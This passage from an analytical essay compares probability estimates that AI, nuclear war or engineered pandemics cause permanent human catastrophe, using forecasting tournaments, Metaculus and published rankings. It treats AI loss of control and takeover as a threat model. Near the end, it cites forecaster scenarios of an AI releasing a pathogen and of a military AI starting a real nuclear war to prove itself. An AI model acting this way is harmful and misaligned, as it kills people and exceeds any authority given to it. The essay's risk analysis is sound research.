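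The threshold of 5,000 people has a slight effect in the opposite direction. It is well above Rodriguez's minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000, so some outcomes the tournament counted as extinction might not be permanent.

A follow-up study in April and May 2023 used a wider definition, but only for AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and met one of these conditions:

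- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years.

This definition is much more precise than Ord's, and narrower. World output was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so the first condition requires a fall of about 99 percent. Neither condition would hold if AI systems ran a rich economy and permanently controlled a billion people, although Ord would call that an existential catastrophe. One reader of the study thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. Rosenberg told readers in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the researchers had considered several definitions and got some key members of the concerned side to agree to this one.

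The median sceptic moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant moved from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' figure is lower than the 0.38 percent that superforecasters gave in the tournament, even though it covers more outcomes, because the researchers chose people for their scepticism. The two figures therefore can't be used to measure how much collapse adds to the risk of extinction alone. The study also included permanence in its question, as most AI estimates do, and did not ask separately about recovery.

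The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent.

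The sceptics' answer rose 250-fold, from 0.12 to 30 percent, while the concerned group's only doubled. The period also changed, from less than a century to a thousand years, so dividing 0.12 by 30 doesn't show that the sceptics expected humanity to recover from nearly all AI disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics spread the risk fairly evenly over the whole period, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. An even spread would put only about 2 of the sceptics' 30 percentage points by then. Dividing 0.12 by 2 gives 6 percent, but that isn't a proper q either, because a period of low well-being need not kill anyone.

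One of the main disagreements the researchers identified was whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which bears directly on q. The two sides also disagreed about how quickly AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond, all of which affect p as well as q.

### How the early forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Participants had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7 percent, and AI experts gave it 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

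Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were less accurate than an extrapolation of current trends. Accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on extinction, so the scores don't show whose long-term forecasts to believe. They are even less informative about q, since no catastrophe has occurred. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

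The errors about AI still matter for the reversal. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone who expected slow progress then would probably give a higher p today. A survey after the tournament partly tested this by asking people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. If their q stayed at 18 percent, an r of 1 percent would require a p of 5.6 percent, which is higher than the 4 percent they gave for a nuclear catastrophe. AI would then rank first for both catastrophe and extinction.

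### Asking for the conditional probability directly

Metaculus asks for the second factor directly, which avoids dividing medians. In its Ragnarök series, it asks whether a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of people would go on to reduce the population by at least 95 percent. The AI question (*Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019) and the nuclear question (*Ragnarök Question Series*, 2018) have attracted the most answers. The series also has a climate question by Tamay and an "other risk" question for hazards the other questions leave out.

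| Cause of the catastrophe | Chance that at least 95% of people die | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 30% | 309 |
| Other risk | 24% | 30 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5% | 196 |
| Climate | 1% | 188 |

The figure for AI is six times that for nuclear weapons, somewhat less than the superforecasters' ratio of nearly ten. The ratio supports the tournament's main result because it comes from a different group of people and does not depend on dividing medians.

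The figures are not values of q, since a 95 percent loss would leave about 400 million people alive. Rodriguez's highest estimate of the chance of extinction after a 90 percent loss is one in ten. If that chance applied to these extreme nuclear catastrophes, q for extinction would be 0.5 percent, about a quarter of the superforecasters' figure. The same adjustment might be wrong for AI if a hostile system was still active.

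Other questions on the site also allow an estimate of p. A Metaculus page lists a 30 percent chance that the population falls by at least 10 percent within a five-year period before 2100, and a 37 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives a p of about 11 percent for AI, and multiplying again by 30 percent gives a 3.3 percent chance that AI kills at least 95 percent of people. These results are close to the AI experts' 12 and 3 percent and several times higher than the superforecasters' figures, although a 95 percent loss is less extreme than extinction.

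Hadshar quotes older Metaculus forecasts of 3.99 percent for an AI catastrophe and 1.9 percent for the more extreme outcome. Dividing the second by the first gives an implied q of 48 percent, well above the 30 percent that users gave when asked directly. We should expect some difference, because the forecasts come from different dates and partly different people, but the gap is still a reason not to treat any implied q as precise.

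Users have little reward for careful answers to these direct questions, because the questions stay open until the end of 2099 and each can be tested only if the catastrophe it describes happens first. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. For climate, the median is 1 percent but the mean is 6.6 percent.

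## How far the factors must move to change the ranking

Five published rankings estimate the chance of permanent loss from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. AI comes first in all of them, if we use the midpoint of the range in Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report. The table lists the rankings' values of p and q, along with estimates that cover only one or two of the hazards. It leaves out Denkenberger's and Sandberg's models of nuclear war, which count partial losses of the future.

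| Source | Hazard | Threshold | p | q | r | Is q stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI | Loss of control | 10% | 100% | 10% | Absent (100% by definition) |
| Ord | Engineered pandemic | None | None | None | 3.3% | Absent |
| Ord | Nuclear war | Full-scale war | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | Stated |
| 2008 survey | AI | 1 billion deaths | 5% | 100% | 5% | Implied |
| 2008 survey | Engineered pandemic | 1 billion deaths | 10% | 20% | 2% | Implied |
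| 2008 survey | Nuclear war | 1 billion deaths | 10% | 10% | 1% | Implied |
| 2015 report | AI | Infinite threshold | 0–10% | Possibly 100% | 0–10% | Implied |
| 2015 report | Synthetic biology | Infinite threshold | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | Implied |
| 2015 report | Nuclear war | Infinite threshold | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% | Implied |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI | 10% of people die | 2.13% | 18% | 0.38% | Implied |
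| Superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pandemic | 10% of people die | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.01% | Implied |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear war | 10% of people die | 4% | 1.9% | 0.074% | Implied |
| Experts, 2022 | AI | 10% of people die | 12% | 25% | 3% | Implied |
| Experts, 2022 | Engineered pandemic | 10% of people die | 3% | 33% | 1% | Implied |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear war | 10% of people die | 8% | 6.9% | 0.55% | Implied |
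| Carlsmith, 2021 | AI | $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% | 38% | 5.1% | Implied |
| Fodor | AI | Takeover | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | Stated |
| Fodor | Engineered pandemic | Release of a disease that could cause extinction | 0.02% | 1% | 0.0002% | Implied |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological terrorism and warfare | 5 billion deaths | 0.19% | 10% | 0.019% | Stated |
| 80,000 Hours | Nuclear war | 10% of people die | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Implied |
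| Grilo, 2022 (corrected) | Nuclear war | 10% of people die | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | Implied |

The 2008 survey, the 2022 tournament and Grilo count only extinction, while Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse. Most of the figures cover about a century, but Carlsmith's stop at 2070. Comparisons between hazards are safest within one source because the thresholds differ so much.

### The break-even value of q for nuclear war

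Suppose someone accepts a source's figure for AI and its chance of nuclear war, but doubts its view of recovery. The break-even non-recovery probability, q*, is the value of q at which nuclear war would tie with AI:

q* = (r for AI) / (p for nuclear war).

If q* is above 1, no tie is possible, because q can't exceed 100 percent.

On Ord's figures, q* is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so raising q alone cannot bring nuclear war level with AI. Even if war were certain to end humanity's potential, it would have to be at least 10 percent likely, twice Ord's figure. Raising p alone would not be enough either, since at Ord's q of 2 percent even a certain war would have an r of only 2 percent. Both factors would have to rise, for example to a 50 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of permanent ruin if war occurs, each ten times Ord's figure.

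| Figures used | r for AI | p for nuclear war | q* | q for nuclear war in the same source | q must rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 5% | 200% | 2% | No tie possible |
| Ord, with AI at 2% | 2% | 5% | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Ord, with Fodor's figure for AI | 0.05% | 5% | 1% | 2% | Nuclear war already ranks higher |
| 2008 survey | 5% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 2015 report, midpoint for AI | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.1% | 1000 |
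| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 4% | 9.5% | 1.9% | 5 |
| Experts | 3% | 8% | 38% | 6.9% | 5.5 |

Ord said that a total AI risk of 2 percent would not be so different from his own estimate of 10 percent. Even if AI risk were 2 percent, nuclear risk would equal it only if humanity were 20 times as likely as Ord thinks never to recover from a full-scale nuclear war.

Fodor's AI estimate reverses the order, since its q* of 1 percent is below Ord's q of 2 percent. But this comparison combines Ord's view of nuclear war with that of a critic who thinks Ord exaggerates other risks. Hadshar lists Fodor's figure as 0.0005 percent, which would lower q* to 1 in 10,000. Fodor's four steps multiply to 0.0005, or 0.05 percent, so the percent sign in that list is probably a mistake.

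The superforecasters' ranking is the easiest to reverse. Their q* of 9.5 percent is just below the 10 percent that the 2008 survey implies for a similar death toll. Someone who used the superforecasters' estimates for AI and for the chance of nuclear catastrophe, but the survey's implied figure for extinction after such a catastrophe, would rank nuclear war very slightly above AI.

That near-tie may depend on slow AI progress. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median of 1 percent for extinction from AI, and Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe stayed the same, q* would be 25 percent using the superforecasters' figures and 75 percent using the experts'.

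### The break-even value for engineered pandemics

Ord gave no p for engineered pandemics, so q* depends on what we assume about it:

| Figures used | r for AI | p for engineered pandemics | q* | q for engineered pandemics in the same source | q must rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, if p is 5% | 10% | 5% | 200% | 67% (needed for 1 in 30) | No tie possible |
| Ord, if p is 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 33% (needed for 1 in 30) | 3 |
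| Ord, if p is 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 6.7% (needed for 1 in 30) | 3 |
| 2008 survey | 5% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 2015 report, midpoint for AI | 5% | 1% | 500% | 1% | No tie possible |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.8% | 48% | 1.3% | 38 |
| Experts | 3% | 3% | 100% | 33% | 3 |
| Fodor | 0.05% | 0.02% | 250% | 1% | No tie possible |

For Ord, the survey and the experts, a factor of about 3 is enough to change the ranking, but their values of q are already high, which leaves little room for such an increase. For q to rise that much on the experts' figures, every engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have to go on to kill practically everyone.

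Lowering Ord's AI figure is an easier way to change his ranking. If it were 2 percent, engineered pandemics would rank first at 3.3 percent, whatever their values of p and q.

### If people could take back control from AI

Ord's 10 percent for AI most naturally means a permanent loss of control. If we instead read it as the chance of any loss of control, including losses that people later reverse, then r for AI is 10 percent multiplied by the chance that the loss is permanent. AI would tie with engineered pandemics if 33 percent of losses were permanent, and with nuclear war if 1 percent were. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he puts climate change at about 1 in 1000, mainly because of effects that nobody has modelled, so AI would also tie with climate change at 1 percent.

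We can do the same calculation for the other rankings, using each source's own p for AI:

| Source | p for AI | q for AI that ties with engineered pandemics | q for AI that ties with nuclear war | Source's own q for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, read as any loss of control | 10% | 33% | 1% | None |
| 2008 survey | 5% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 18% |
| Experts | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 25% |

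People disagree enough about permanence to reverse Ord's order for AI and engineered pandemics. Fodor thinks a takeover would be permanent in 10 percent of cases, and Shah thinks it would be in 99 percent. With Fodor's estimate, Ord's AI figure falls to 1 percent, which is below his figure for engineered pandemics but still ten times his figure for nuclear war. To bring AI down to the level of nuclear war, someone would have to expect people to reverse 99 of every 100 losses of control, and no published estimate comes close to that.

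One group in the tournament nearly reached the break-even value. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers had an implied q for AI of 4.8 percent and an r of 0.088 percent, just above the 0.074 percent that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear war. Hadshar notes that people who scored well on this measure tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk generally, so this group's own figure for nuclear war was probably also lower, which would widen the gap between the two risks.

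### Which pairs can swap within the margin of error

Ord's margin of error is a factor of 3 either way, so the true ratio between two of his figures could be 9 times smaller than the published one. In general, if every figure could be wrong by a factor of k, two hazards can swap places only when their figures differ by less than k². The square root of the ratio is therefore the smallest error that produces a tie:

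| Pair | Ratio of Ord's figures | Error in each figure that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI and engineered pandemics | 3 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear war and natural pandemics | 10 | 3.2 |
| Engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 33 | 5.8 |
| AI and nuclear war | 100 | 10 |
| Engineered and natural pandemics | 333 | 18 |
| AI and natural pandemics | 1000 | 32 |

Changing the estimates by up to a factor of 3 can swap only AI and engineered pandemics. AI would still rank just above nuclear war even if we applied the factor of 3 separately to p and q. For nuclear war, p and q would rise to 15 and 6 percent, giving an r of 0.9 percent. For AI, Ord's 50 percent chance that it arrives and 20 percent chance of losing control if it does would fall to 16.7 and 6.7 percent, giving an r of 1.1 percent.

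But a factor of 3 is far too narrow for q, since estimates of the chance of recovering from a collapse range from 10 to 99.9 percent. The next table keeps Ord's chances of war and loss of control and varies only the chance of never recovering from each. The AI columns use Ord's reading, Carlsmith's 38 percent and Fodor's 10 percent, although the last two are for slightly different events.

| q for nuclear war | r for nuclear war | AI loss always permanent (r = 10%) | 38% permanent (r = 3.8%) | 10% permanent (r = 1%) |
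|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (80,000 Hours) | 0.005% | AI higher by 2000 times | AI higher by 760 times | AI higher by 200 times |
| 2% (Ord) | 0.1% | AI higher by 100 times | AI higher by 38 times | AI higher by 10 times |
| 10% (2008 survey) | 0.5% | AI higher by 20 times | AI higher by 7.6 times | AI higher by 2 times |
| 90% (certain collapse, pessimistic about recovery) | 4.5% | AI higher by 2.2 times | Nuclear war higher by 1.2 times | Nuclear war higher by 4.5 times |

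Nuclear war comes out ahead only in the bottom row, which assumes that every full-scale war would destroy civilization everywhere and that the pessimists are right about recovery. Ord's reasons for doubting that civilization would collapse everywhere, such as the likely survival of industry in New Zealand, therefore matter more to the ranking than the argument about whether survivors could rebuild.

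These tests show which swaps are possible, not how likely they are. For that, suppose the errors are independent and two thirds of estimates fall within a certain factor of the truth, with larger errors becoming rarer along a bell curve. The chance that Ord has a pair in the wrong order is then:

| Two thirds of estimates are within a factor of | AI and engineered pandemics | Engineered pandemics and nuclear war | AI and nuclear war |
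|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 30% | 24% |

With errors of a factor of 100, AI would be about as likely to rank below engineered pandemics as above them. It would still be more likely than not to rank above nuclear war.

### The optimizer's curse

The last table treats every estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. That assumption is unsafe for the top-ranked hazard, because overestimated hazards are more likely to rank first. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose hazard A has a true risk of 0.25 percent and hazard B a true risk of 1 percent. If a researcher estimates A at 2 percent and B at 1.1 percent, A ranks first only because of the researcher's mistake.

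The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, built a simulation to see how large the effect might be:

1. Draw 100 hazards whose true risks follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Risks ten times higher are ten times rarer.
2. Multiply each true risk by a random error. About two thirds of the errors are within a factor of 100 in either direction.
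3. Rank the hazards by the resulting estimates, and compare the top estimate with that hazard's true risk.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

In the median run, the top estimate was about 60,000 times too high. Typically, a hazard that appeared to have a 1 in 100 chance of destroying humanity really had around a 1 in a million chance.

With 10 hazards instead of 100, the median overestimate was a factor of about 1000. Each tenfold reduction in the typical error cut the overestimate by a factor of about 100.

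A variant of the model is more relevant to the comparison between AI and nuclear war. In it, titotal made half of the hazards "grounded", with typical errors of a factor of 10, and half "speculative", with typical errors of a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative hazard looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's risk estimate for AI is only 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal concludes that Ord could reasonably rank nuclear war higher if he thought the AI estimate was much more uncertain, but doesn't insist that he should.

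Several readers objected to the model's settings. One, dan.pandori, pointed out that the true risks mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude, so the errors were bound to decide the ranking. titotal replied with a run in which the true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude and the errors were smaller, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

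Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model assumes very dangerous hazards hardly exist. This is the model's most important weakness. With titotal's settings, only 1 hazard in 100,000 has a true risk above 1 percent, so the model implies that an estimate of 1 percent is almost certainly mistaken before anyone looks at the evidence. titotal chose a power law because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but admits that the argument isn't very strong. Those patterns describe how often small and large events of one kind occur, so they are weak evidence about how the chance of extinction varies between AI, asteroids and disease.

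The figure of 60,000 is also a median, but someone deciding what to do without knowing the true risk should use the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. On titotal's assumptions, a hazard with an estimate of 1 percent has a median true risk of about 1 in 3 million, but an average true risk of about 1 in 85,000, because a few such estimates are roughly right. Judged by the average, the estimate is about 850 times too high, which is still a huge correction but much smaller than 60,000.

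A correction of any size changes the ranking only if it affects some hazards more than others. As a reader called MaxReith noted, if all the estimates are equally noisy, the hazard with the highest estimate is still the best choice. We can check this by applying titotal's assumptions to Ord's two figures and taking the average true risk in each case:

| Risks ten times higher are rarer by a factor of | Typical error for AI | Typical error for nuclear war | Ord's 1 in 10 for AI becomes | Ord's 1 in 1000 for nuclear war becomes | Ranks first |
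|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 200,000 | AI |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 14,000 | Nuclear war |
| 3.2 | 100 | 10 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1000 | AI |

So the curse can put nuclear war first only if AI estimates are much noisier than nuclear ones and very dangerous hazards are rare enough. The first condition is plausible, because individual answers about extinction in the tournament varied far more for AI than for nuclear weapons. The second is a guess about how dangerous hazards are in general, and nobody has data on that. One reader, Jim Buhler, doubted that people have any such prior expectation that applies across very different causes.

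It is also unclear whether AI came first through the kind of search the model describes. Jack_S argued that several people identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked or quantified it. titotal thinks early overestimates spread through a small community, so later rankings repeated them. The people behind the 2008 survey, the 2015 report and Ord's book overlap, which fits titotal's account but doesn't show that their shared estimate was too high.

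### Whether the numbers are reliable enough for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no similar past cases. Astronomers can also use a theory to work out the frequency of large asteroid strikes from thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record on other questions.

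Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show skill at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. If they forecast different sets of events, telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. If both answer the same questions, as in a tournament, it would still take roughly 100,000 questions under the first rule.

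Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates a tiny risk is penalized very little. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the higher end of their range.

The spread of answers in the 2022 tournament supports the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 percent or more. Dividing those two figures by the nuclear experts' p of 8 percent gives a q* for nuclear war of 3 percent and 150 percent. The nuclear experts' own q was 6.9 percent, so the choice of AI expert can decide whether nuclear war already ranks above AI or would rank below it even with a q of 100 percent.

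The way a question is asked can matter even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, quotes the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates. They were 5 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction from AI when the survey asked for percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

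These figures are too unreliable to use as absolute levels of risk, but AI's share of the total changed little, from two fifths in percentages to half in odds. Ratios between hazards may therefore be more reliable than the individual figures. This is only one comparison, though, and the respondents weren't experts.

Break-even values avoid part of the problem because they are conditional. Anyone who accepts Ord's 10 percent for AI and 5 percent for nuclear war must rank AI first, whether or not those figures have a sound basis. But this only helps people check that their beliefs are consistent. It wouldn't give a government the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor think it needs for burdensome policies, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly. They don't object to academic forecasting or to companies using it.

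Their argument also applies to recovery after a nuclear war or pandemic. Forecasters have no past worldwide collapses to learn from, no tested theory of rebuilding and no track record of predicting recovery. So the unreliability of AI estimates is not a reason to rank the other hazards higher.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available about an AI catastrophe, but points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. Lohn promotes other ways to express uncertainty about AI risk.

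### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, cover AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. (Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor.)

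They chose not to make probabilities the main result because the evidence for many of the hazards is thin, and they would have had low confidence in any probability, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because the hazards arise in such different ways.

They put the likelihood of a supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year. For nuclear war this century, they report published estimates from negligible to over 80 percent, and they call the likelihood for AI deeply uncertain. The 80 percent figure is for any nuclear war, but even if it applied to a full-scale war, q* against Ord's AI figure would be 12.5 percent, about six times his q.

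Severity covered deaths, damage to ecosystems, economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. The highest category for deaths, "billions or more", includes both a war that kills 2 billion people and one that kills everyone, and q mostly measures the difference between them.

Willis and colleagues treat recovery as a separate step. Their diagram runs from an event to one of four outcomes (not catastrophic, catastrophic, collapse of civilization or extinction), and from there to recovery or no recovery. They rate how well researchers understand each step but don't assign probabilities. They have high confidence that extinction is permanent. They have medium confidence in their understanding of how humanity would recover from a catastrophe, because past recoveries provide some evidence. They have low confidence in their understanding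 of recovery from a collapse of civilization. They stress that low confidence means the current view could easily change, not that recovery is unlikely.

Unlike the other risks, AI has no options for response and recovery in their list of ways to reduce each risk. The entry is "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are too uncertain, whereas the options for nuclear war include stockpiles of food and medicine and plans to keep governments working. Ord's AI estimate has the same gap.

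### When one death toll could belong in two rows

Willis and colleagues list amplifying other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, among the most significant consequences of AI. This is a problem for any ranking because if an AI system designs a disease that kills everyone, the deaths could count under AI, engineered pandemics or both.

Hadshar quotes forecasting teams in the 2022 tournament that mentioned AI releasing a pathogen or leading armies into nuclear war. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes a simulated test of its ability to start a nuclear war, then decides to prove itself by starting a real one.

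If people had counted many of these deaths twice, the separate risks should add up to more than the total, but for superforecasters they add up to less. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards other than disease sum to 8 percent for catastrophe and 0.47 percent for extinction. Their medians for the total, which the organisers asked about separately, were 9 percent for catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction. This is weak evidence against double counting, because medians need not add up and the total also includes causes the organisers didn't ask about.

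Moving shared cases from one row to another can change the order without changing anyone's beliefs. Two hazards tie when the amount moved is half the difference between their probabilities. On Ord's figures, AI and engineered pandemics would tie if 3.3 of AI's 10 percentage points came from AI-made diseases and we moved those points to the pandemic row. Nuclear war would tie with AI if we moved almost 5 of AI's 10 points to the nuclear row.

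Moving cases between rows also changes q. Suppose AI systems have a 0.5 percent chance, not included in Ord's 5 percent, of starting a full-scale nuclear war, and humanity never recovers from half of those wars because the AI is still active afterwards. Counting them in the nuclear row would raise p only from 5 to 5.5 percent, but it would raise q from 2 to 6.4 percent, even though recovery from other nuclear wars would be no less likely.

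Ord measures a risk factor by how much removing it would reduce total risk. Applying this method to the ranked hazards would avoid having to choose one row for a risk that fits two. A disease made by AI would count in full under both AI and engineered pandemics, since removing either would prevent it. The rows would no longer add up to the total, but each would show how much eliminating that hazard first would reduce total risk.
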